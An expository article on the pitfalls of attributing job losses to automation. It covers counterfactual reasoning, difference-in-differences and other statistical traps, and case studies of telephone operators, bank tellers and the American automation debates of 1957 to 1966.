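# Why attributing labor market changes to automation has repeatedly gone wrong

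## What it takes to show that automation caused a job loss

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Some commentators have blamed it for unemployment, lost factory jobs, falling labor force participation and wider wage gaps, and others have just as often said it was not to blame. Both sides have often been wrong, in disputes ranging from the telephone switchboard to generative AI. Usually this was because another economic change happened at about the same time as the automation, or because a statistic that seemed to measure automation also measured other things.

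Displacement is the loss of work to a machine or program that now does the task. Technological unemployment is the joblessness that follows if displaced workers do not find work elsewhere. Yale Brozen, a business economist at the University of Chicago, based a 1965 lecture on this distinction, late in the American automation scare of those years. In the lecture, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, Brozen granted that automation displaces people but denied that it adds to the number of unemployed. Displacement alone does not show whether unemployment will rise, because that depends on what happens in the rest of the economy.

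### Four different claims

The claim that automation "took jobs" may mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a machine took over a task, that an occupation shrank, that a group of workers ended up worse off, or that total employment fell.

Observers can establish that a machine reduced the labor needed for a task by comparing the workplace before and after it arrived, but they can infer little about headcount from that. In the Chicago Booth lecture, Brozen cited a US Department of Labor study of large firms that had introduced electronic data processing. The computers cut the labor needed for the tasks they performed, yet total employment at 17 of the offices rose by 7 percent on average from December 1953 to December 1957, though it fell at four of them.

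Showing that a machine eliminated jobs in an occupation takes a count of those jobs over time and some reason to think that the machine reduced the count. The count may instead have fallen because customers went elsewhere, or because employers handed the work to a contractor whose staff appear under another heading. Even a real decline need not ruin the people in the occupation, since some retire and others change jobs, so researchers have to follow individuals to learn what happened to them. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) used Swedish records and found that occupational decline cut workers' average cumulative earnings from 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 percent. In the 2019 version of the study, Edin and colleagues reported considerably larger losses for workers who had started at the bottom of their occupation's pay range.

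Workers can also be harmed without a wave of layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do much of their work, and most sharply among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. Counting only layoffs would miss this change, though the pattern alone does not show that AI slowed hiring.

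Showing that automation reduced total employment requires data on the whole economy, including industries that did not automate, and on the supply of workers. Barr (2026), in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, reported that both US job creation and labor force growth had been near zero over the previous year. When the labor force is barely growing, employment can stay flat without automation being the cause.

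Findings about one group of workers and findings about total employment can seem contradictory and still both be true. In its literature review, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, along with studies that find little evidence of an aggregate effect. If such a group held 1 percent of all jobs and its employment fell by 16 percent in absolute terms, total employment would fall by 0.16 percent, which ordinary swings in hiring could hide.

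### Why the effect on jobs can have either sign

Economists usually divide the effect of automation on labor demand into three parts. The displacement effect is the direct one, in which machines do what workers did. The productivity effect comes from lower production costs, which let firms cut prices and sell more. Customers also spend some of the money they save on other things, so employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming and hardware maintenance. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks always raise labor demand.

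Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 chairs a week, and a new machine lets 80 people make the same number. If lower prices raise sales by 10 percent, the factory needs 88 people. If sales rise by 25 percent, it needs 100 again, and if they rise by 30 percent, it needs 104. If the machine also needs five technicians to look after it, the totals for the 10 and 30 percent rises become 93 and 109. The same machine cuts jobs in one market and adds them in the other because buyers respond differently to the lower price. Farming resembles the first market, because people eat only so much however cheap food becomes.

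Much of automation's effect on jobs occurs outside the firm that automates. The makers of the machine may hire, and so may businesses where customers spend what they save when the firm's prices fall. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of the research, warns that studies limited to some firms or industries cannot capture the reinstatement of labor elsewhere. Such studies can also overstate job gains, because a firm that automates and grows may be taking orders from rivals that then lay people off.

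The three effects need not cancel out. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry data that US employment had grown more slowly over the preceding three decades because displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity growth had slowed. By their account, a technology that displaces many workers but lowers costs only a little is worse for labor than one that lowers costs a lot.

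### The employment identity

A popular shortcut avoids these complications by starting from the definition of labor productivity, which is output per hour worked (or, more crudely, per worker). Rearranging the definition gives

employment growth = output growth − labor productivity growth.

If output grows by 1 percent and productivity by 3 percent, employment falls by about 2 percent. This relationship is exact when growth is measured in logarithms and a good approximation when the percentages are small. It holds whatever happened to the industry, so nobody can use it to find a cause.

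A hypothetical industry has two plants. One is mechanized, and its 600 workers produce $80 million of goods. The other relies on handwork, and its 400 workers produce $20 million. Average output per worker is $100,000. Imports then drive the second plant out of business, and nothing changes at the first. Employment falls 40 percent and output falls 20 percent, so average output per worker rises by a third, to about $133,000. Measured in logarithms, productivity growth accounts for 56 percent of the job loss. An analyst who equates productivity growth with automation would therefore attribute more than half of the job loss to machines, even though neither plant added any.

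*Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman 2018) describes a real case of this kind among American makers of wooden bedroom and dining room furniture. Imports from Asia hurt them from the late 1990s, most of the large plants closed, and employment in the industry halved between 1997 and 2007. One very large plant that seemed to have survived was importing all its wooden furniture from China. Changes like these raise measured productivity by removing labor-intensive work from the American figures.

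Statisticians' adjustments for quality can have the same result. They count a better computer as more output. If buyers would pay 15 percent more for this year's model, 100 new machines count as 115 old ones. Suppose a factory that needs one worker per computer switches to the new model and cuts production from 100 computers to 87. It cuts 13 jobs, but its measured output stays at about 100 (87 × 1.15). The identity then attributes all 13 lost jobs to productivity growth, even though each computer still takes one worker to make. The result therefore depends heavily on which industries are included. Houseman found that higher productivity growth accounted for 85 percent of the gap in employment growth between manufacturing and the private sector from 1977 to 2016, but for 39 percent once computers and electronics were left out of both.

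Even where machines did raise productivity, they also affected the output term, because lower costs bring lower prices and more sales. Labeling the productivity term "technology" and the output term "demand" therefore treats the effects of a single cause as if they had two separate causes.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Claiming that automation caused a job loss means comparing what happened to jobs with what would have happened without that automation. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and most disputes over automation and jobs are fundamentally about that estimate.

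Suppose a new machine can do much of the work in certain jobs. In the three years after its arrival these exposed jobs fall by 8 percent, while other jobs fall by 3 percent. Blaming the machine for all 8 points would ignore whatever pulled the other jobs down, perhaps a recession. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

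estimated effect = (−8) − (−3) = −5 percentage points.

Difference-in-differences is the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences, according to *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that exposed jobs would also have fallen by 3 percent without the machine.

Now suppose that in the three years before the machine arrived, exposed jobs fell by 6 percent and other jobs by 4 percent. This earlier 2-point difference is a pre-trend, and it points to a confounder, another cause that moves together with automation and can be mistaken for it. Perhaps the exposed jobs are mostly in firms that borrow heavily, and interest rates had been rising. Similarly, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that unemployment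 risk in exposed occupations began to climb in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and that its rise relative to other occupations tracked interest rates.

In the invented case, the size of the machine's effect depends on which counterfactual the researcher picks.

| Without the machine, exposed jobs would have... | Counterfactual change | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| moved like other jobs | −3% | −5 points |
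| moved like other jobs, with the earlier 2-point gap repeated | −5% | −3 points |
| repeated their own earlier decline | −6% | −2 points |

Finding no pre-trend would be only partly reassuring. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that tests for pre-trends often have low power, meaning they frequently miss a trend that is there. With a small sample, a researcher could fail to distinguish the 2-point gap from chance, declare the trends parallel and report the full 5 points. Reporting only the studies that pass the test adds further distortion, since some passed by luck.

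One remedy Roth and colleagues discuss is to assume that the trends diverged after the event by no more than they had before it. Here that allows an error of 2 points in either direction, so the effect lies between 3 and 7 points. The last row of the table, where exposed jobs repeat their own past, gives 2 points, which is outside that range even though the range makes the finding of harm look robust. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) makes the general criticism that checks built on pre-trends can suggest high robustness even when another defensible trend would substantially change the conclusion.

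Subtracting the earlier gap can also be a mistake. Difference-in-differences assumes no anticipation, meaning that the machine has no effect before it arrives. If employers ordered the machine in advance and stopped hiring while they waited, it also caused the earlier 2-point gap. Its effect over the whole six years would then be 7 points, but a researcher who subtracted the earlier gap would report 3.

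Another way to deal with confounders is to use an instrument, a source of variation in the supposed cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose the machine's manufacturer opened service depots in half the country's regions for reasons unrelated to local business, and firms near a depot bought more machines. In regions with depots, 60 percent of firms adopt the machine and exposed jobs fall by 9.5 percent. In the other regions, 20 percent adopt it and exposed jobs fall by 6.5 percent. An extra 40 points of adoption therefore goes with an extra 3 points of job loss, which implies a loss of 7.5 points if every firm adopted. If the two groups of regions are equal in size, average adoption is 40 percent, and the machine accounts for 3 of the 8 points by which exposed jobs fell overall. This estimate would be invalid if the manufacturer chose port towns, where imports were destroying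 the same jobs. Research on Chinese imports faces the same problem when it uses shift-share designs, which measure a region's exposure from its mix of industries.

None of these comparisons measures the effect on total employment. Roth and colleagues note that the basic method assumes no spillovers from the affected group to the other. Automation routinely produces such spillovers. In the model in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), the productivity effect is the same for every occupation and only displacement differs, so comparing occupations cancels out the productivity effect.

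If the invented example has 100,000 exposed jobs and 300,000 others, and we ignore the pre-trend, difference-in-differences can give the same −5 points whether the machine raised or lowered total employment. If cheaper goods raised employment by 2 percent in both groups, both would have fallen by 5 percent without the machine. The machine then eliminated 3,000 exposed jobs and added 6,000 in the other group, a net gain of 3,000. If instead the displaced workers' lost spending lowered employment by 1 percent in both groups, the machine eliminated 6,000 exposed jobs and 3,000 others, a net loss of 9,000.

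### False attribution and false denial

False attribution means blaming automation for a job loss that something else caused, and false denial means denying that automation caused a loss when it did. Either error leads to the wrong remedy.

When unemployment rises because aggregate demand, the total spending in the economy, has dropped, the usual response is lower interest rates or more public spending. Officials who wrongly blame automation will instead diagnose structural unemployment, a mismatch between workers and the available jobs. They may then hold back the stimulus and pay for retraining, which does little for people when employers have few vacancies. Houseman observes that those who attribute the decline in manufacturing to automation tend to treat it as inevitable, which draws attention away from trade and exchange rates. Misattribution can also harm individuals. Frank and colleagues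 found that graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT, so a student who avoided such courses because of the headlines may have given up a useful skill.

Wrongly denying that automation caused a job loss can also lead to bad policy. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, another speech by a Federal Reserve governor, warned that ordinary monetary policy may be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, and that education and workforce policy may suit the problem better. A central bank that denied the cause could keep stimulating the economy and raise prices. Cook also noted that demand for coders had fallen while overall unemployment remained low, at 4.3 percent. Somebody who cited only the overall rate could refuse help to coders, even though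 that rate doesn't measure demand for their work.

Brozen's lecture stated flatly, on thin evidence, that the number of jobless was no greater than it would have been without automation. His main support for this counterfactual claim was that the number of Americans in work had risen from 63 million in 1955 to 71 million ten years later, but the total might have risen faster or slower without automation. He blamed the minimum wage for joblessness among the unskilled, because it had gone from 29 to 51 percent of average manufacturing earnings between 1949 and 1963. He may have been right, but two series rising together is the same sort of evidence that others were using against automation.

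Modern studies can wrongly dismiss job losses from automation in a less obvious way, by treating an imprecise estimate as evidence of no effect. An estimated loss of 3 points with a margin of error of 4 is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of 7.

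## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Before dial telephones, operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 percent of working American women did this job, as did 4 percent of young, white, US-born working women. Mechanical switching let callers dial local calls themselves, and it reached American cities one at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to estimate the effect on jobs, and it is one of the clearest cases of researchers tracing job losses to a machine.

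### Comparing cities that switched at different dates

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business through some two dozen regional companies, began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917. Regional managers made the decisions, and similar towns could convert years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its switchboards until March 1939. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover, known as a cutover, took a few minutes.

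Feigenbaum and Gross found the cutover dates in an AT&T document and by reviewing over 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census.

Because cities switched to dial service at different times, those that had not yet switched can serve as a comparison group. Between the 1920 and 1930 censuses Lawrence switched and Lowell did not, so the change in Lowell indicates what would have happened in Lawrence without dial service. Lowell switched in the 1930s, and cities still without dial service became its comparison. Repeating this difference-in-differences comparison over many places and dates makes it harder to attribute the job losses to a confounder. The Depression struck every city in the same years, whereas a confounder that explained the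 losses would have to affect each city at about the time of its own cutover.

Staggered designs can produce biased estimates because a standard regression also uses places that have already switched as comparisons for places that switch later. Suppose Lowell's cutover cuts some measure of employment by 5 points in the 1930s, while Lawrence is still losing 2 points from its earlier cutover. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of 3 points, which is too small. Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates were at little risk of this bias because more than 90 percent of their cities never switched during the period, and the effect appeared immediately and then held steady. Three newer estimation methods gave similar results.

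The design also depends on parallel trends, and cutover dates weren't random. Larger cities tended to switch earlier because each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so manual switching becomes very expensive as a network grows. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) concluded that the demands of a growing network mattered more in AT&T's decision to automate than the state of the labor market. They therefore allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

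A shortage of workers might both encourage a company to automate and help the displaced women find other jobs, which would hide the harm from automation. Feigenbaum and Gross's results did not change when they adjusted for each city's expected job growth. They also found no systematic difference in employment trends in the decade before a cutover.

### Existing operators and later cohorts

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The operators who stayed on to handle long-distance calls and inquiries tended to be older and more experienced.

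To learn what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their names at marriage. They used family trees that genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators, then compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighborhoods.

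Ten years on, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a reduction of about one-third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, the cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. The effects would have been larger if turnover had not already been so high, at as much as 40 percent a year.

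Women who reached working age later fared better. Cutovers lowered the share of women aged 16 to 25 who were operators by 0.66 percentage points, but their estimated effect on the share with any job was a rise of 0.03 points. These figures cover white women born in the United States, who held about 90 percent of operator jobs. The estimate for overall employment is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it doesn't quite exclude the possibility that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

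The jobs that grew provide better evidence. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. If the missing operators had left the workforce, these shares would still have risen, because shares must add up to 100 percent, but restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work about 0.2. Restaurant jobs paid less and absorbed mainly the youngest women. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but their data came from a single census and could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

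Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before, which fits the reinstatement effect. Cheaper or faster telephone service does not explain the recovery, because telephone companies typically raised their rates after a cutover and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. In cities where the Depression began most severely, however, employment fell after cutovers, so the harm from the same machine depended partly on aggregate demand.

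National totals would have hidden most of the effect of dial service on operators' jobs. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, an increase of 35 percent, although by then 32 percent of AT&T's telephones were on dial. The growth of the network had created more operator jobs than dial eliminated. By 1940 the total had fallen to 153,000, but a skeptic could have blamed the Depression for the decline.

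### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who argue that automation does not destroy jobs have often relied on the national number of bank tellers. President Obama had mentioned cash machines as an example of technology replacing workers. The Conversable Economist blog post *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) contrasted his example with data collected by James Bessen of Boston University, which showed that teller numbers held steady and even rose slightly.

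*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling financial products. According to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the country had 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

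In Bessen's urban figures, new branches made up for most, but not all, of the teller jobs lost to smaller staffs. For every 100 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,000 tellers, there were later 143 branches with 13 each, or 1,859 tellers, which is 7 percent fewer. Whether that loss is small or large depends on how many branches banks would have opened without cash machines.

Banks would probably have opened some new branches even without cash machines. Many states had long restricted how many branches a bank could open, and banks generally could not open branches in other states. States relaxed these rules from the 1970s onward, and a federal law of 1994 cleared the way for branches across state lines. Deregulation is a confounder because it overlapped with the spread of cash machines and could have produced the same growth in branches. Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation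 paradox* quotes Bessen as giving deregulation part of the credit. The estimated effect of cash machines depends heavily on how much of the growth is attributed to deregulation.

| Share of branch growth due to cash machines | Tellers without the machines | Effect of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | −141 |
| Half | 2,430 | −571 |
| None | 2,860 | −1,001 |

The table may exaggerate the losses because it counts the whole drop from 20 tellers per branch to 13 as the effect of cash machines. An old edition of *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, describes banks opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls. If these were smaller than traditional branches, they lowered the average number of tellers per branch without a machine replacing anyone.

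Bessen's account of tellers has no adequate comparison group. States deregulated at different times, so a researcher with state-level figures on tellers and cash machines could attempt a staggered comparison like the one for telephone operators. On their own, the teller figures show that an occupation can keep its numbers while machines take over part of its work, but they don't show whether banks would have employed more tellers without the machines.

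### The later fall in teller jobs

In that old edition of *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 608,000 tellers in 2006 and expected new branches to raise the number to 689,000 by 2016. It later projected a loss of 41,800 jobs, or 8.3 percent, between 2016 and 2026, which implies that there were only about 504,000 tellers in 2016. Even that projection understated the decline. The current edition, from August 2026, gives 339,200 jobs in 2025, 44 percent below the 2006 figure, and projects 294,500 by 2035.

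Claims that teller employment was growing persisted after it had begun to fall. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, reported that it had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000. That figure converts hours worked in census surveys into full-time jobs, so it is not directly comparable with the Bureau's count, but the Bureau's numbers imply that about 100,000 teller jobs had disappeared over the preceding decade. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds, while employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010.

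The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in teller jobs mainly to online and mobile banking. Customers who deposit checks by phone have less reason to visit a branch, so banks need fewer branches. The Bureau also expects more capable cash machines and kiosks that connect customers to a teller by video to reduce staff at the remaining branches.

This explanation is plausible, and the timing partly supports it. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports that the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Teller jobs fell by about a sixth between 2006 and 2016, so branch closures cannot account for the early part of the decline. The average branch must have employed fewer tellers, as it would if fewer customers came to the counter. But banks were also cutting costs after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Bureau's outlook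 is an expert judgment that does not estimate how many tellers banks would have employed without online banking.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as automation. Bessen excludes self-service, where customers do work that employees used to do, as with airline ticket kiosks. He also excludes obsolescence, which he says ended the occupation of telegraph operator. With these exclusions, he concludes that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators disappeared largely because of automation. Depositing a check by phone could also count as self-service, although software now does much of what the teller did. Under a narrow definition, a technology can eliminate an occupation without those jobs being counted as lost to automation.

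### Bessen's demand model

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, offers a general account of why the same kind of technology adds jobs in one period and cuts them in another. The model assumes competition, so that prices fall in step with labor costs. If output per worker rises by 1 percent and wages stay the same, the price falls by about 1 percent. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales therefore grow by ε percent, while each unit takes 1 percent less labor, which gives

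percentage change in employment ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker.

Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose 100 weavers at a mill make 10,000 yards of cloth a week, and a new loom doubles output per weaver and halves the price of cloth. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to about 28,300 yards, and at 200 yards per weaver the mill needs 141 weavers. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise only to about 14,100 yards and the mill needs 71.

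Bessen argues that one industry can pass through both stages. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, they also buy it for less important uses, such as curtains. Once most wants are satisfied, further price cuts increase sales only a little. If the elasticity is 1.5 for the first doubling of output per weaver and 0.5 for later ones, employment rises from 100 to 141 after the first doubling, then falls to 100 after the second and 71 after the third.

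American cotton textiles followed roughly this course. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold and the mills hired more workers. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 in 2011. Bessen acknowledges that imports caused some of the later losses, especially from the mid-1990s. The model also reproduces the rise and fall of employment in steel and car manufacturing reasonably well.

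Bessen's model may not explain what happened to bank tellers, even though their numbers rose and then fell as it predicts. The model requires that a product have no close substitutes, or that their prices change little. Online banking is a close substitute for visiting a branch, and it became far cheaper and more convenient. Demand for branches could therefore have fallen even if customers still wanted more banking services. The model also does not explain the recovery after telephone cutovers, because callers did not get lower prices and the new jobs appeared in other industries.

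### Judging one occupation at a time

Telephone operators were easier to study than most workers affected by automation. The census gave them their own occupational code, machines took over their main task, and newspapers printed the date of the change. Researchers could therefore tell which technology displaced which workers. This is harder across a whole economy, because software and robots arrive gradually, perform many different tasks, and leave few workplaces unaffected for comparison.

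Comparing cities is precise but, like comparing occupations, misses effects common to both groups. It also does not show what would happen if employers automated many occupations at once. The cutovers removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs at a time when office work was expanding. If more jobs had been lost, the employers who hired these women might not have had room for them all.

Studies of a single occupation can also miss job losses in related occupations. When desktop publishing let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, employment of designers grew while typesetters lost work, so a study of designers alone would have made the software look purely beneficial. Bessen estimated the size of this effect using American data since 1980. Average computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth about 1.7 percent a year faster, but occupations grew more slowly when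 other workers in their industry used computers. Accounting for this reduced the difference to 0.45 percent a year.

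## The American automation scare of 1957 to 1966

Americans had already argued about technological unemployment between the world wars. A statement quoted in *Unemployment in the United States*, a record of testimony from that period, traced the worry to the census of manufactures, which counted fewer factory workers in 1923 than in 1919 and fewer still in 1925. Total spending then collapsed in the Depression. Real output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment reached about 25 percent. Machines seemed even more to blame than before, because output per hour grew quickly over the 1930s while millions were out of work. Spending on the Second World War later brought unemployment below 2 percent, although employers kept their machines. That recovery persuaded many economists that weak aggregate demand had been the main cause, but it was an imperfect test because the armed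 forces had also taken millions of men out of the civilian labor force.

The second scare followed a slower rise in unemployment. The unemployment rate averaged 4.2 percent over the 1948 to 1953 business cycle, 4.4 percent over the 1953 to 1957 cycle, and 5.9 percent over the 1957 to 1960 cycle. Another recession raised it to 7.1 percent by May 1961, according to a later Conversable Economist post. In February of that year, Time magazine had reported that many labor experts put much of the blame on automation. In May, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining workers whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete.

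A 1964 essay in Commentary magazine cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. The country added 4.3 million nonfarm jobs from 1957 to 1963, but 65 percent of them came from government payrolls and purchases, and only 5 percent were full-time jobs that private industry created on its own. Private hiring therefore appears to have been weak, but either automation or a shortage of spending could have been the cause.

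### Structural and demand explanations

Economists who blamed unemployment on lasting changes in the economy came to be called structuralists. One of the most prominent was Killingsworth of Michigan State University, whose *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979) looked back on the case he had put to the Senate in 1963. By his definition, structural unemployment can result from any basic change in the economy, including new technology, the relocation of industries and shifts in consumers' tastes, so automation was only one of the causes he had in mind.

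Killingsworth argued that the demand for labor had "twisted." Farm jobs were disappearing while education, health care and research were expanding, so employers wanted fewer workers with little schooling and more with a lot of it. Workers were adapting, but too slowly. As evidence, he cited unemployment rates, which were rising for the less educated and falling for the better educated. He accepted that weak overall demand was part of the problem, but he expected a large stimulus to cause shortages of skilled workers, and so push up prices, before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

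The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution went much further in a 1964 memorandum. It argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines had begun a new era of production, in which displaced workers would come to depend on welfare payments. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books called this speculation. In January of that year, Fortune had reported that no major American industry yet had a fully automated process. The Department of Labor had studied 36 large industries and found only 14 in which computers might control production, and eight of these, including oil refining, were already highly mechanized.

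Structural explanations of unemployment appealed to people with opposite politics. Some on the left took automation as proof that the economic system needed drastic change. Some conservatives welcomed a diagnosis that implied retraining instead of budget deficits. Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin warned in 1961 that attacking structural unemployment with a massive stimulus would cause inflation, as Time's *The Economy* reported.

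President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, blamed the rise in unemployment on inadequate demand. The Council agreed that structural unemployment existed but saw no evidence that it had increased since the war, and so did not think it could explain the rise. It attributed the weak demand to "fiscal drag." As incomes rose during a recovery, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, which drained purchasing power before the economy reached full employment. The Council proposed a tax cut, eventually worth $13 billion, to bring unemployment down to 4 percent. Congress was then spending about $130 million a year on the main federal training program, a hundredth as much, and Killingsworth complained that the Council did not object to that ratio.

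Both sides could explain why unemployment was concentrated among people with little education. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, compared the labor market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, where the applicants they find most attractive stand. If there are 100 workers and 94 jobs, the six at the back stay unemployed, and they will mostly be the least educated even if all six could do the work. Training one of them moves that person forward and somebody else back. If spending rises and employers want 97 workers, three of the six find jobs. On the structural view, employers would instead leave some of the new jobs vacant or bid up the wages of people already in work.

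Data on who was unemployed at a given time therefore could not settle the argument. Researchers had to find out whether vulnerable workers were doing worse than expected given the overall unemployment rate, or wait to see what happened when demand rose.

### The 1961 committee study

In 1961 the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, with Edward Kalachek doing most of the work, compared vulnerable groups with their own past. They started with the years 1948 to 1957 and, for each occupation and industry, fitted a line relating the group's unemployment rate to the overall rate:

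expected group rate = a + b × overall rate.

Here b is the number of points by which the group's rate usually rises when the overall rate rises by one point. The staff then put the actual overall rate for 1960 into each equation to get the counterfactual, the unemployment rate each group would have had if its old relationship with the overall rate had continued. They compared these expected rates with the actual ones. If automation had been displacing unusual numbers of factory workers, actual unemployment should have been higher than expected in the occupations and industries most exposed to it.

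For an invented group with a = 1 and b = 1.5, the unemployment rate is 7 percent when overall unemployment is 4 percent, and 10 percent when overall unemployment is 6 percent. That increase follows the group's past pattern, so with overall unemployment at 6 percent, only a group rate above 10 percent would suggest a new problem.

Unemployment was lower than expected in most of the groups that the staff had classed as technologically vulnerable, and also among blue-collar workers and in the goods-producing industries overall. The Council extended the study to 1962 and cited it repeatedly. Robert Solow of MIT reached a similar conclusion in lectures in 1964. According to the 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, he found that regional differences in unemployment had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and that the distribution of unemployment among occupations and industries had not changed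 over ten years.

Killingsworth replied that the committee's staff had tested a claim nobody had made. The staff had defined the structural hypothesis as the claim that unemployment had stayed high since mid-1957 even though demand was adequate and there were enough jobs for everyone. He wrote that no structuralist had said demand was adequate in those years, claimed that structural change had suddenly surged in 1957, or defined structural unemployment to match the occupations and industries in the official statistics.

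The complaint about demand does little to undermine the study, which accounts for weak demand by including the overall unemployment rate. The other two complaints are more serious. If machines had been steadily displacing blue-collar workers since 1948, the line fitted to 1948–57 would already reflect some of that displacement, and later rates could match the line even as displacement continued. Killingsworth's twist also concerned schooling, which varied widely within each broad occupation. Statisticians classified unemployed people by their last job, so a school dropout who had never had a job did not count in any occupation.

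The method is also less sensitive than it looks, because blue-collar unemployment is part of the overall rate. Suppose blue-collar workers make up 40 percent of the labor force and have a b of 1.5, and automation adds 2 points to their unemployment rate and nothing to anyone else's. The overall rate rises by 0.8 points, so the equation predicts a rise of 1.2 points for blue-collar workers, and only the remaining 0.8 points look unusual. Their actual rate would still be higher than predicted, but Kalachek's group found that it was lower. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden wave of factory automation after 1957, but weak evidence about a slower change that hurt people with little schooling.

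### Productivity while unemployment was rising

Many people also believed that productivity was growing faster than ever. The Commission found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent a year over the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. But the earlier period included the Depression, and much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, annual growth had risen only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The Commission concluded that technological change had sped up without any sharp break.

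The timing does not fit the automation explanation either. Between 1953 and 1960, by the Commission's figures, output grew by 2.4 percent a year and the labor force by 1.5 percent. Unemployment rose from 2.9 percent to about 5.6 percent, so employment grew by about 1.1 percent a year and output per worker by about 1.3 percent. Average hours fell by about 0.6 percent a year, so output per hour grew by roughly 2 percent. The same calculation for 1947 to 1953, when output grew by 5.2 percent a year, gives between 4 and 5 percent. Productivity growth therefore slowed as unemployment rose. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that productivity was growing unusually fast in the late 1950s.

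Slow productivity growth contradicts the simple argument that unemployment rose because productivity had accelerated. But it does not rule out automation as a cause, because productivity growth often slows when sales are weak and firms keep staff they are not fully using.

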